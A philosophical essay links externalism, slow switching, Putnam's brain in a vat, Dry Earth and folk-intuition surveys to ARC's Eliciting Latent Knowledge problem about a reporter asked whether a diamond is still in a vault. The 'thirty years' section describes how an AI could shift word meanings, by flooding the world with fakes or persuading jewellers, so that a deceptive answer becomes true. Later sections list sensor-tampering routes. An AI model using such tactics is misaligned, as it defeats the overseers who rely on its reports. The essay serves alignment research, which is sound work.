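An externalist, a follower of Chalmers and an internalist like Farkas all tell the reporter to say "no" to a new screen. If the woman's rule is the one Putnam describes, the externalist and Chalmers also agree about every stone in the table of answers. Chalmers accepts that thoughts have wide content, since the subjunctive intension depends on the thinker's surroundings, and he sees no need to decide which intension is "the" content. Externalists can tolerate part of this view. Frances, for instance, defends externalism without addressing arguments for an additional kind of content that doesn't fix truth conditions. But Chalmers claims his narrow content does have truth conditions.

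He also claims that narrow content explains what people do. If the woman and her twin each want to wear a diamond tonight and believe that there is one in the vault, both will open it. We can explain this without mentioning carbon. Burge replies to arguments of this kind that causes can act locally even if we classify mental states by their relations to the environment. A reporter doesn't have to explain why the woman opens the vault, so it could ignore this part of the dispute.

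On Chalmers's account, a speaker can't be wrong about her own word after learning all the relevant facts and reasoning perfectly, because her judgment under those conditions defines the word's epistemic intension. An externalist might disagree. If "diamond" refers to the most natural class that fits her use of it, as Lewis's view suggests, that class could be the carbon stones even if she would insist, knowing all the chemistry, that the twin substance counts too. Asked whether a twin-substance stone is a diamond, the reporter should then answer "yes" on Chalmers's account but "no" on the externalist's, and if the externalist is right, questioning her would never reveal her mistake.

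## What should the reporter say when the fake has lasted for years?

Externalists think the woman's surroundings help determine what she means by "diamond". If so, a fake that lasts long enough might change what she means. The answer "yes, there is a diamond in the vault" could then go from false to true without any change in the vault.

### Slow switching

The standard example comes from Tyler Burge and Paul Boghossian in the late 1980s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) retells it. Someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he never notices the change. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O, so he is wrong when he calls the XYZ in his glass water. But as he keeps using the word around XYZ and in conversation with people on Twin Earth, it gradually comes to refer to XYZ. If he says "There is water in this glass" about a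 glass of XYZ, the sentence is false in his first week and true years later.

Something similar could happen on Earth. British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive", the names of two salad greens that look alike to an untrained eye. An American who moves to Britain could end up using "endive" for a different plant without realizing it.

Philosophers disagree about what happens to Oscar's old concept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes several views. The new concept might replace the old one, or Oscar might keep both, so that "water" means H2O when he remembers his childhood and XYZ when he orders a drink. His new concept might also cover both liquids, or there might be no fact about which concept he is using. Suppose someone replaced all the world's diamonds with look-alike stones thirty years ago, and the woman asks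 whether there is a diamond in the vault. If the new concept has replaced her old one, the answer is "yes". If she has both, the answer depends on which one she is using, and she may not know she has two.

Jane Heal is one of the few externalists who have asked when a switch is complete. She points out that if we asked Oscar in his first few days on Twin Earth what he means by "water", he would give a mixed list, including last week's bath on Earth and the glass in front of him. She suggests that the switch happens when samples from the new planet, which he remembers and can recognize, replace the ones from Earth as the standard. Sanford Goldberg would interpret Oscar by his current surroundings unless there is a reason not to, such as his having only just arrived. Another reason might be that Oscar is recalling a particular event on Earth, at least if he would reject the Twin Earth interpretation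 on learning about the move.

Oscar can't tell by introspection that his word has changed meaning. Burge points out that Oscar can't be wrong when he judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", because making the judgment involves having the thought. But he can't tell from this whether the thought is about H2O or XYZ. Likewise, the woman could be mistaken when she assures the reporter that she means what she has always meant by "diamond".

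### A screen that runs for thirty years

Even if the thief's screen has been in front of the lens for thirty years, the word "diamond" may have kept its meaning, because the woman still sees diamonds in shops and on people's hands. One screen makes little difference to the samples that fix what the word refers to. The reporter should answer "no", as on the first morning.

To change the word, the AI would have to do much more. Suppose it removes every diamond, so that people meet only fakes. Putnam's rule refers to most of the stuff that speakers have been calling by the word, but this leaves open which period counts. If people met real stones at a steady rate for twenty years before the change, the fakes would become the majority after the following times:

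| Samples that set the standard | Fakes appear as often as the stones did | Fakes appear ten times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Everything people have called "diamond" in those twenty years and since | 20 years | 2 years |
| Everything they have called "diamond" in the past ten years | 5 years | 11 months |
| Only samples from before the change | Never | Never |

This is only an illustration, because Heal's account depends on which samples people remember and recognize, and those may not be the ones they see most often. But if later samples count at all, an AI could speed up the change by showing people more fakes.

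The answer also depends on what the fake is. Look-alike stones can replace diamonds in everything people do with diamonds, as XYZ replaces water in everything Oscar does. If the woman learned about the swap after thirty years, she might say that these stones are what she now means by "diamonds". She would more likely say that a screen had fooled her for thirty years, because she always thought she was looking at something solid. This makes it much harder to argue that her word has come to refer to screens. An internalist like Farkas doesn't need the word's reference to change even in the case of the look-alikes, since on that view they counted as diamonds from the first day.

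An AI might do better to change how people talk. On Burge's view, what people mean by "diamond" depends partly on the jewellers they defer to. If the AI persuaded jewellers to call white sapphires "diamonds", "yes" could become the true answer about a white sapphire without any change to the stones. Internalism doesn't completely rule out this strategy, because the AI could also teach children a different concept, which would then be in their heads.

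The change in language would also remove the disagreement that was supposed to expose a bad reporter. Once "diamond" covers the fake, people would judge the answer "yes" to be true, and they would be right. The direct translator and the human simulator would agree again, although the owner still wouldn't have the stone she wanted to protect.

If she asks before anyone carries out such a plan, the answer is still "no", because she is using the word with its present meaning. It is harder to decide what the reporter should tell people who ask after the language has changed.

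### Putnam's brain in a vat

The most extreme case is someone who has never encountered the real thing. In 1981 Putnam imagined a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat, where a machine gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. The machine exists by cosmic coincidence, so the brain has no link to the outside world even through a builder. Putnam argued that this brain couldn't truly think that it was a brain in a vat:

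- A word can refer to a kind of thing only if the speaker has had some causal contact with things of that kind, or with things in terms of which the speaker could describe them.
- The brain has had no such contact with brains or vats.
- Its word "brain" therefore refers to something else, if it refers to anything. This might be brains in the image, or the features of the program that produce experiences of brains.
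- It isn't a brain in the image, inside a vat in the image, so its sentence "I am a brain in a vat" isn't true.

If someone outside a vat says "I am a brain in a vat", that is false too. Putnam concludes that the hypothesis refutes itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shorter version. If I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" doesn't refer to brains. But my word "brain" does refer to brains, so I am not a brain in a vat. Anthony Brueckner objects that if I don't know whether I speak English or the vat's language, I can't assume that my word refers to brains. One reply is that I only need to know that I speak my own language, whichever it is, and in it I can always say that "brain" refers to brains. But then I should say the same when I suppose that I am in a vat, which undermines the first premise.

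Critics also often object that if Putnam's reasoning were right, we couldn't know what our own words mean. Ludwig (1992) rejects this objection in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* but criticizes Putnam on other grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* says it is far from clear what the argument proves.

Thomas Nagel's objection is the most worrying one for an overseer. He says that if the argument works, he should express his doubt differently: "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am". Suppose the woman has lived in a vat all her life and, while walking in the simulated world, asks whether she is looking at a screen. In her language, "screen" refers to the simulated screens she has seen, and she isn't looking at one of those. A truthful reporter would say "no", even though a machine produces everything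 she sees.

Putnam's argument doesn't rule out a recent deception. If someone moved your brain to a vat last night, your words would keep their old meanings for at least a while, so "I have hands" would be false.

### Chalmers on lasting simulations

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that people who have always lived in a computer simulation of a whole world are mostly right about that world. He starts with three claims about what reality might turn out to be like:

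- Computation underlies physical processes.
- Our minds are outside physical space but interact with things in it.
- Beings outside physical space created it.

Someone who learned all this, and that the computation was a simulation designed by those beings, should conclude that tables exist and are made of bits. Chalmers then argues that "I have always been in a simulation" amounts to the same hypothesis, so it doesn't make ordinary beliefs false either. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, he again argues that most of our beliefs are true if we live in a perfect simulation.

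This argument doesn't assume a causal theory of reference. Chalmers thinks such theories are too vague about which causal connections matter. "Phlogiston", a word from an abandoned theory of burning, had plenty of causal connections to the world but referred to nothing.

He gives a different verdict if the simulation is recent. Someone connected to a simulation yesterday may believe he is in a Las Vegas casino when he is in a laboratory in Tucson. His belief is false because the world where he has lived most of his life anchors his concepts, so he is thinking of the real Las Vegas. The woman who learned "diamond" from real stones and sees a screen today is in a similar position.

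The thief's screen reproduces only how the diamond looks, so even a lifelong screen isn't a simulation in Chalmers's sense. A simulation reproduces the causal structure of the physical world, so a simulated diamond has a simulated weight and scratches simulated glass. Chalmers contrasts *The Matrix* with *The Truman Show*, in which a man lives among actors and props without knowing it. Truman is right about the table in front of him but wrong about much that is further away. The woman is likewise right about the monitor on her desk and wrong about the vault, so Chalmers's reasoning supports answering "no" about the diamond, however long the screen has been running.

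Critics could object that a simulated world has the wrong spatial arrangement, because nothing inside the computer is laid out like a street or a room. Chalmers replies that spatial words may work like "water" and refer to whatever causes our spatial experiences. He adds that physicists take seriously the idea that space arises from something that isn't spatial.

Hanley (2016) raises a different objection in *Skepticism revisited*. Chalmers accepts that some words keep their meaning in a simulation, probably including "friend", "action" and "envatted" (his term for being connected to a simulation), though "hair" and "Tucson" change theirs. Hanley thinks "desert" and "city" are as likely to keep their meaning as "friend" is. If so, when someone in a vat in Tucson believes that she isn't in a desert city, her belief seems false, even if she has no word for Tucson itself. "Thief" may be another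 such word. Someone in a simulation who believes that no thief has ever taken anything of hers could be wrong because of a theft in the world outside.

These words could also help an overseer. If "envatted" keeps its meaning, a woman in a lifelong simulation can ask whether she is envatted and get a truthful "yes". But she would have to think to ask, and Hanley argues that we may be unable to tell which words are safe to use this way.

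### Dry Earth

On Dry Earth, where water has only ever been an illusion, people mistake holograms for lakes and rivers. What does their word "water" mean?

Their word "water" might apply to any liquid with the superficial features they believe water has, or it might be unable to apply to anything. Gabriel Segal argues that neither view suits an externalist. If the word couldn't apply to anything, then even a clear, drinkable liquid that started falling as rain tomorrow wouldn't be what they call "water", which is hard to believe. If it applies to any liquid with the right superficial features, Segal thinks the externalist is making an arbitrary exception, because those features would fix the content whatever the surroundings.

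Korman (2006), in *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*, replies that externalism is a view about natural kinds and doesn't cover words that have no samples. He suggests that our use of "water" follows conditional rules, which agree with Putnam's account when there are samples. When there are none, under these rules the word applies to anything with the features people believed water to have.

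People on Earth and Dry Earth can share all these rules, and their surroundings determine which one applies. This view is close to the shared rule in two-dimensional semantics, though Korman says one can accept the view without accepting that theory.

In another objection, Boghossian assumes that our concept of water is simple, like a single symbol, whereas "clear, drinkable liquid" has parts. He says that if people on Dry Earth use the word "water" just as we do, their surroundings can't determine whether their concept has parts. In *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water*, Larkin replies that a simple concept can apply to exactly the same things as a complex description. For example, a child could learn "bachelor" as a single concept before learning "unmarried", and it would still apply to exactly the unmarried men.

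We can adapt Dry Earth to the vault by supposing that people have only ever seen screen images of diamonds. The reporter's answer then depends on what their word means:

| What is in the vault | "Diamond" means the images | "Diamond" means any hard, clear stone of the kind people imagine | "Diamond" can't apply to anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a screen | Yes | No | No |
| A carbon stone | No | Yes | No |
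| A look-alike stone | No | Yes | No |

Korman's rule gives the middle column, which seems the most sensible. People who had always wanted a hard, clear stone would presumably be delighted to get one and disappointed to learn about the screens. Putnam lets the brain in a vat refer to images, yet people on Dry Earth refer to none of their holograms. Chalmers's account suggests that the cases differ because a full simulation has something behind the appearances that behaves like water, and Dry Earth doesn't.

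### Fixing the meaning at a date

If the danger is that the AI will change what words mean, we could have the reporter use the meanings they had before the AI acted. Christiano and colleagues do something similar when they trace a strawberry back to a time before the AI. Let $t_0$ be the chosen date and $s_{<t_0}$ the samples from before it. Putnam's rule becomes

$$x \text{ is a diamond} \iff x \;\,\mathrm{same}_K\; s_{<t_0}.$$

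For words that depend on experts, the reporter would also follow how the experts used them before $t_0$. Even if the AI filled the world with look-alikes or persuaded every jeweller to redefine "diamond", the reporter would still answer "no" when asked whether a look-alike is a diamond. This works because nothing the AI does after $t_0$ can change which stones people handled before then.

The AI could still destroy the evidence about those stones. If it altered the records, the predictor might become unsure what people used to call "diamonds", and the reporter would have to average over the possibilities. The date also has to come before any interference. If an earlier AI system had already changed how jewellers use the word, setting the date just before the present system started would preserve that change.

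The date also doesn't settle what "same kind" means, for example whether it includes laboratory-grown stones. The date adds little for words like "friend", whose meaning may not depend on samples.

Words that people learn after $t_0$ are harder. If the AI discovers a new gem and people name it, there are no samples from before $t_0$. We could define the name in older words, such as "the blue stone from that mine", but this drops the idea that the name applies to whatever has the same underlying nature. We could also give each new word its own date, but the AI may have chosen the samples from which people learned the word.

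The same problem arises when people born later use old words. Suppose the woman's granddaughter has met only look-alikes and asks whether there is a diamond in the vault, which contains a look-alike. If she intends to use the word as her grandmother did, the right answer is still "no". But if the look-alikes now set the standard for her whole community, her question is about those stones and the right answer is "yes". A reporter that keeps to $t_0$ would then be answering a question she didn't ask. Such a reporter might also tell someone born in a lasting simulation that there are no diamonds, tables or trees around her, although on Chalmers's view most of her beliefs about such things are true.

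With a fixed date, the reporter would also ignore changes in meaning that people make for good reasons. Jewellers might decide, after an open debate, to count a new kind of stone as a diamond. We could move the date forward whenever people change a word's meaning knowingly and freely, but we would then need to know whether the AI had influenced their decision. Or the reporter could keep the date and give both answers when the old and current meanings lead to different ones. It would tell the granddaughter that the vault contains what people now call a diamond, but not what they called one before $t_0$. The reporter would still have to work out what her word means now, so we would still need a theory of how meanings change.

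## What do people say when appearance and underlying nature come apart?

A reporter that gives the granddaughter two answers has to know what people around her count as a diamond. Philosophers have mostly consulted their own intuitions about such cases, and in the 2020 survey more of them favored externalism than internalism. But the reporter will answer ordinary people in their own words, so what those people would say about a stone that looks like a diamond but isn't carbon matters more. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have asked people about similar cases, usually involving water or gold.

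### Hidden natures

According to psychological essentialism, people think that the members of many categories share a hidden nature that causes their visible features. Cain (2012), in *Essentialism, Externalism and Human Nature*, explains that people needn't know what this nature is. A child may think that something inside dogs makes them dogs without knowing what it is. Psychological essentialism is a claim about how people think, so it could be true even if dogs have no essence, and philosophers often take Darwin to have shown that they don't.

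Cain describes a classic experiment in which Frank Keil showed children and adults a picture of a raccoon and told them that someone had dyed its fur, given it plastic surgery, inserted a smell sac and altered its behavior. He then showed them the result, which looked like a skunk. Adults and children over seven consistently said that it was still a raccoon. For the vault, this counts against the view that appearance determines what is inside. The experiment doesn't distinguish the kind reading from the history reading, because the animal kept both its original insides and its origin.

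Psychological essentialism also gives externalists a possible answer to Farkas's demand that speakers already have a fairly clear idea of molecular structure. If people assume that diamonds have a hidden nature without knowing what it is, they could intend "diamond" to refer to whatever has that nature before anyone had heard of carbon. But Cain argues that psychological essentialism undermines a common form of externalism. He stresses that even in Putnam's account, the outside world affects what a word means partly because of what speakers intend and assume.

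Psychologists disagree about which categories people believe have an underlying nature. Keil includes only living things. Susan Gelman adds substances like water but leaves out artifacts, while Paul Bloom thinks children are essentialists even about coffee pots and works of art. Gelman's view would probably cover a diamond, since it is a substance, but only Bloom's would cover the vault's locks and cameras.

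Malt (1994) tested whether a hidden nature explains how people use the word "water". The four experiments in *Water Is Not H2O* involved 159 undergraduates, who estimated how much H2O various liquids contain. If people call a liquid water because of its H2O, their estimates should predict which liquids they call water, but they predicted this poorly. Tobia and colleagues note that participants thought tea was 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, although salt water is presumably water and tea isn't. Malt's other measures suggested that a liquid's use, location and source may matter too.

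Defenders of essentialism have replied to Malt. One could say, for instance, that tea is mostly water but has a more useful name, just as we call a ring a diamond ring even when it is mostly gold. We also can't infer from estimates for ordinary liquids what people would say about a liquid that looks and tastes like water but contains no H2O.

### Water that is and isn't water

A 2018 study by Corcoran asked people that question, along with similar ones about gold and tigers. The answers averaged near the middle of the scale but clustered in two groups. Tobia and colleagues suspected that many people accept both answers and pick one only because they have to.

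Each of 600 people recruited online read one story. In Corcoran's story about gold, a mining company finds metal on an asteroid that matches gold in every observable property but consists of compound molecules instead of gold atoms. Participants could say that the metal is gold or that it isn't. They could also say that there is a sense in which it is gold, but that ultimately, given what it really means to be gold, there is a sense in which it isn't truly gold at all. The table shows the answers of those who passed the comprehension questions.

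| Thing in the story | Is a member in one sense but not in another | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal that looks like gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Animal that looks like a tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Liquid that looks like water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Other participants read about things that differed from the familiar kind in both appearance and underlying structure. Between 69% and 81% of them said the thing simply wasn't a member of the kind, so people don't choose the two-sense answer in every case.

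Gold is the closest of the three to diamond, because both are valuable and most buyers can't test them. Hardly anyone called the asteroid's metal gold without qualification, but only about a quarter gave Putnam's answer without qualification. So a reporter that answered only "yes" or "no" about a look-alike stone might leave out something most people would want to add.

In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the long answer separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the thing looked right but had the wrong structure, the average rating was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it isn't". Both are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

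The stories may have encouraged the two-sense answer, because each ends with scientists reporting that the difference is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". That nearly amounts to saying that the thing counts for everyday purposes. About a third of the participants in the first experiment failed the comprehension questions, and including them weakened the effect of appearance but didn't remove it.

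Tobia and colleagues cite several other studies that also suggest appearance matters, including one by Braisby, Franks and Hampton from 1996. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) describes three experiments in which ordinary speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central. Their judgments were also gradual and depended on how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. These results fit poorly with both Putnam's rule, on which a sample either is the same kind of thing or isn't, and the internalist view that only superficial features matter.

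### Two senses, one mixture, or the purpose of the question

Tobia and colleagues think their results best fit the idea that a word like "water" has two senses, one for things with the right superficial features and one for things with the right underlying nature. "Book" similarly has two related senses, a bound object and the work printed in it. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon defended an account of this kind in 2016. They think that people readily switch between the senses and that context can determine which one applies.

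A rival explanation is that people have a single criterion that combines appearance and nature. Let $a$ be how well a stone matches ordinary diamonds in appearance and $n$ how well it matches them in underlying nature, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If $w$ is the weight that people give to appearance, a simple version of the criterion is

$$m = w\,a + (1-w)\,n,$$

where $m$ is the degree to which the stone counts as a diamond. A perfect look-alike with the wrong structure has $a = 1$ and $n = 0$, so $m = w$. If $w$ is about one half, the stone is a borderline case. Someone might then say that it is a diamond in a sense and isn't in a sense, as they might say of a man who is 5 feet 11 inches that he is and isn't tall. On the two-senses view, it isn't borderline at all. It is fully a diamond in one sense and not one in the other.

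Hampton and colleagues, in *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, report results that fit the mixture fairly well. When people categorized plants and animals, three things had similarly strong effects: how the organism looked and behaved, an inner biological function, and how its offspring looked and behaved. For artifacts, current function mattered more than appearance or the maker's intended function. But averages like these could also arise if each person switched between senses or if different people preferred different ones.

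Tobia and colleagues propose testing whether people also say that the 5-foot-11 man is really tall in a sense and really not tall in a sense. If they do, agreeing with both statements would be weaker evidence for two senses.

They also consider whether people call the Twin Earth liquid "water" only in a loose, non-literal sense. They doubt this because of a similar case, in which a mother has no feelings for her children and looks after them only to seem caring. People say that she is clearly a mother in one sense and not a mother at all in another, and they don't seem to be using "mother" loosely. The comparison gives this doubt some support, but "mother" has moral associations that "water" lacks.

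The purpose of the question may also affect the answer. Tobia and colleagues gave 456 people the stories about look-alikes, and some also read about a rule. One rule required a university to provide students with water for practical science tests, and another required a town's residents to get approval before filling a home pool with water. People were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid water under the town's rule, and the results for gold and tigers were similar. Either explanation allows for this, because a purpose could select one of two senses or change the weight $w$.

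However, the effect was small, with purpose accounting for only about 4% of the variation in people's ratings. Two further experiments used fish that were just like salmon except for modified genes, and again people were more willing to call them salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. Purpose accounted for about 5% of the variation among 150 people recruited online and 7% among 193 graduate students, most of them at elite universities. People given the same purpose therefore still disagree a great deal, and a reporter couldn't predict their answers from purpose alone.

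These explanations call for different replies about a look-alike stone. If "diamond" has two senses, the reporter should say which one it is using or answer for both. If the word has one mixed criterion, calling the stone a borderline case would be more accurate. The reporter could avoid choosing between these replies by saying that the stone passes the ordinary tests but isn't carbon, at least if the woman knows what carbon is.

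### True or false?

Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009) found much more support for Putnam's verdict than Genone and Lombrozo (2012) did. Koch and Wiegmann (2022), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, suspect that misunderstandings explain part of the difference. In their own pilot studies, some people seemed to think that a statement was true if the speaker believed it, which is close to the appearance reading. If people like this labelled a reporter's training data, they might mark "there is a diamond" as true in the screen case even after learning about the theft, which would favor the human simulator.

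Koch and Wiegmann therefore trained their participants before the experiment. In one exercise, Laura tells a friend that the tomatoes are on special offer, not knowing that the offer has just ended. Participants had to recognize that her statement is false, even if she had good reasons to believe it. In another exercise, they had to judge a statement from 1612 by what "salad" meant at the time. About a quarter of the participants failed the training and didn't go on to the experiment.

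The other participants read about Mary, who travels from Earth to Twin Earth in 1750, points at a pond of XYZ and says, "There is water in the pond." In one version, her group settles there and uses the liquid for forty years, calling it water. In the other, the group falls asleep on arrival and wakes forty years later. In both versions, Mary then repeats her statement about the pond. A second experiment used a similar story about a white crystal that resembles salt. Each experiment had 200 participants, all native English speakers.

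| Story | Said "true" on arrival | Said "true" forty years later | Changed from "false" to "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, in daily use | 16% | 40% | 32% |
| Water, asleep | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| Salt, in daily use | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Salt, asleep | 12% | 16% | 9% |

When Mary arrives, she is in much the same position as the woman whose diamond a thief has just replaced with a look-alike. About 85% of participants said Mary's statement was false, which suggests the reporter should tell the woman "no".

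This looks very different from the experiment by Tobia and colleagues, in which 25% simply denied that the liquid was water. But 79% in that experiment declined to say that it was simply water, and Koch and Wiegmann let people answer only "true" or "false". The results may therefore be compatible, if most people who accept two senses choose "false" when forced to choose. The training may also have changed the results by removing people who found it hard to separate truth from belief.

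The answers after forty years are relevant to the fake that lasts for decades. Many people thought that daily use had made Mary's statement true, but many others disagreed. Forty years asleep made almost no difference. With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error is around ten percentage points, so it isn't clear whether a majority would accept the statement about salt. The reporter couldn't use a survey like this to choose a single answer about a stone that has passed for a diamond for thirty years.

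Koch and Wiegmann take the change as evidence against Kripke's view that a word keeps its reference as long as speakers don't mean to use it differently. They think it gives at least provisional support to Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt, who hold that a word refers to the main source of the information that speakers associate with it. Evans's example is "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island, apparently without anyone intending the change. On his view, a word can lack a clear referent for a long time while speakers still have information from both sources, so a divided response after forty years is roughly what we would expect.

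### Slezak's objection

Slezak argues that externalists let their own knowledge decide what Twin Oscar believes, and he attributes this mistake to a cognitive illusion. The reader of the story, like the narrator of a novel, knows things the characters don't. For example, we know that Clark Kent is Superman, so we can get confused about whether Lois Lane loves Clark Kent. The answer is "yes and no", and Slezak says even ten-year-olds understand why. He thinks Putnam's story creates the same kind of puzzle and hides it by dividing one mind between two Oscars.

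In *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year-Olds*, Slezak argues that counting how many people share the intuition doesn't help. He compares the intuition to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to have different lengths, and writes that anyone who suffers from an illusion needs "diagnosis and a cure, not anthropology". He also rejects Devitt's suggestion to ask only philosophers, because professional training can spread a shared mistake.

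Koch and Wiegmann's training partly answers this objection. Their participants had practised separating what is true from what a speaker believes, and most still said that Mary's statement was false. If they had been mixing up truth and belief, the training should have made that answer less common. It was instead much more common than in Genone and Lombrozo's study, although comparing two separate studies can't show that the training caused the difference.

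Slezak could answer that the training concerned whether what people say is true, whereas he objects to how externalists describe what people think. Mary's statement might be false because her word "water" excludes XYZ, but readers may have assumed that it does because they know chemistry themselves. The "salad" exercise taught them to use the meaning a word had at the time, but it also gave them that meaning. Nobody could tell them what "water" meant in 1750 without deciding the question Putnam and his critics dispute.

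In the vault case, part of what the woman wants is the narrator's knowledge. We can use that knowledge to say what is on the pedestal, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide what she was asking. If she would have been equally happy with either substance, the stone's chemistry doesn't show that she was asking about carbon.

### From people's answers to what a word refers to

How much these judgments tell us about reference depends on how the two are connected. Jylkkä (2008) argues that intuitions about reference are judgments about which things belong to a category. Since our concepts determine these judgments, he concludes that concepts determine reference too. On this view, the experiments are fairly direct evidence about reference. An externalist may doubt this, because a survey in 1750 couldn't have revealed that water is H2O.

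It might still have revealed that people wanted the liquid's hidden nature to determine what counts as water. In *Intuitions, Externalism, and Conceptual Analysis*, Haukioja questions the view that reflection can't tell us anything substantial about what fixes the reference of words like "water". If he is right, asking people about imaginary cases could help uncover the rule that Chalmers thinks the woman shares with her twin, though their answers wouldn't tell us which substance the rule picks out.

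The wording of the question matters too. Genoveva Martí argues that asking people what a word refers to reveals what they think about language, and that researchers should instead study how people use the word. Koch and Wiegmann mostly avoid this problem by asking whether Mary's statement is true. They also asked what her word referred to, and the answers suggest that Martí's concern is justified. About half of the participants said that when Mary arrived, "water" or "salt" referred to the Twin Earth substance or to both substances. In each group, between 26% and 39% of participants said this but also said that her statement was false. Koch and Wiegmann think these people may have answered as if they had been asked what Mary meant to talk about. Anyone collecting labels for a reporter would probably do better to ask whether a statement is true.

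Ordinary speakers may also be the wrong people to ask. Tobia and colleagues compare "water" with "ribosome", a word whose meaning most of us leave to biologists. Their graduate students gave answers similar to the online group's. But the students came mainly from economics, political science, neuroscience and sociology, so their answers are little evidence of what experts on fish would say. If the woman relies on jewellers for the meaning of "diamond", the reporter needs to use the word as jewellers do.

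Even a much larger survey of this kind wouldn't settle the dispute between internalists and externalists. Most of these experiments test whether people count a look-alike as the real thing, which helps us choose between the role reading and the kind reading. To test externalism, an experimenter would need to ask people about the woman and her twin when both vaults hold the same stone. Koch and Wiegmann's comparison between daily use and sleep comes closest, because the pond stays the same while the speaker's history changes. But the Mary who has drunk the liquid for forty years has different memories from the Mary who slept, so an internalist can say that her word changed because of what is now in her head.

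## Which answers does the ELK report ask for?

A reporter could avoid many of these disputes if people asked it only questions on which everyone who knew the facts would agree. The Alignment Research Center restricts ELK in roughly this way. To apply the restriction, Christiano and colleagues have to say which differences in the world make an answer wrong. Their examples imply a view about that, though they don't offer the restriction as a theory of what words refer to.

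### Unambiguous mistakes

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. The breaker wins by showing that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows this. An answer usually counts as unambiguously wrong if the question is about something concrete "out there in the world" that people can easily understand, and the situation is a central example rather than a borderline one. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the real one is a central example of undetectable robbery, but the slow, atom-by-atom robbery is not.

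These examples are about whether a robbery happened, not whether something is a diamond. A thief who leaves behind a genuine diamond of the same quality has still committed a robbery, so the quick swap is such a clear case because of the history reading. If the woman asks whether the thing on the pedestal is *a* diamond, and the fake passes every ordinary test, people who know all the facts may disagree, as they did about the look-alike gold in the experiment by Tobia and colleagues.

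ARC's standard doesn't require any particular answer about such a stone. To solve ELK, a model only has to avoid giving an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than some other answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar rule for training, which compares each answer with an alternative and gives it a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise. If the vault holds only a screen, "yes" gets a loss of 1 and "no" gets 0, but if it holds a look-alike stone, both answers get 0. Both answers also seem to get 0 in the case of the two women who learned "diamond" from different substances, so the disagreement between Putnam and Farkas about that case wouldn't affect the loss.

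### What the predictor knows

The breaker also has to show that the model knows better. Christiano and colleagues list features that together would be strong evidence of knowledge. In the vault, they come to this:

- The woman's question is unambiguously about something in the world, namely whether the diamond is in the vault, both now and in the training examples.
- "Yes" and "no" are very different answers.
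- The diamond's presence has observable effects, and she roughly understands them.
- The AI understands everything relevant about how she uses words, and it answers correctly when she can check.
- What the AI ought to predict depends on whether the diamond is there.
- Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the diamond, and its predictions are better because of this.
- In this particular case, the same feature makes its prediction more accurate than it would have been if the other answer had been right.

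A perfect screen makes the last condition hard to satisfy. The predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond, and this forecast would have been just as accurate if the diamond had stayed. The predictor did need to work out that there would be a screen, because otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal after the theft. The condition therefore fits "Is there a screen in front of the lens?" better than "Is the diamond there?" The predictor could still count as knowing that the diamond is gone, since Christiano and colleagues don't claim that knowledge requires every feature on the list.

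The list raises a bigger problem for look-alike stones. If carbon and the twin substance look the same on camera, and nothing the camera will ever show depends on which is in the vault, tracking the difference doesn't improve the predictor's forecasts. The predictor may then have no knowledge of the stone's composition to elicit, even if everyone agreed on what "diamond" means. It would be more likely to know about the twin substance if a plan involved fetching it, since it would have to track the plan's steps to forecast the footage.

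Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition of the problem until someone solves it. Friedl and colleagues have since tried to make ELK precise with causal influence diagrams, which add an agent's decisions and goals to a causal Bayes net. They describe an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world. From this description alone, we can't tell whether a belief about the twin substance is a belief about what the woman calls "diamond".

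### From what a thing is to why it looks that way

In an appendix on narrow elicitation, Christiano and colleagues consider a different question. They imagine that a powerful AI has been looking after people who look safe on camera. The natural explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on living normal lives, and working sensors recorded this. Christiano and colleagues most want to know whether this explanation is true or something else produced the same footage.

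They list six other things that could have happened. For each, the table gives a counterpart in the vault and the readings of "diamond" on which the woman would still get a reassuring answer. As before, the history reading applies to "the diamond" and the others to "a diamond".

| What produced the footage of people | Counterpart in the vault | Readings that still give "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The data doesn't come from the camera | Someone feeds old footage to the monitor | Appearance |
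| The camera's photodetectors fail | The camera keeps sending its last good picture | Appearance |
| The camera points at a moving picture of a human | A screen stands in front of the lens | Appearance |
| The "humans" are automata | A look-alike stone is on the pedestal | Appearance, role |
| The humans are actors trained to look happy | Another genuine diamond is on the pedestal | Appearance, role, kind |
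| Tiny computers control some of the original humans' neurons | The original diamond is there, but someone has altered its inside | Appearance, role, history |

No single reading catches every case on the list. The history reading works until the last row, where it misses that the thief has altered the original stone without taking it away. The kind reading may catch that change if it is large enough, but it misses the case where one diamond is swapped for another. Asking why the picture looks as it does would expose all six.

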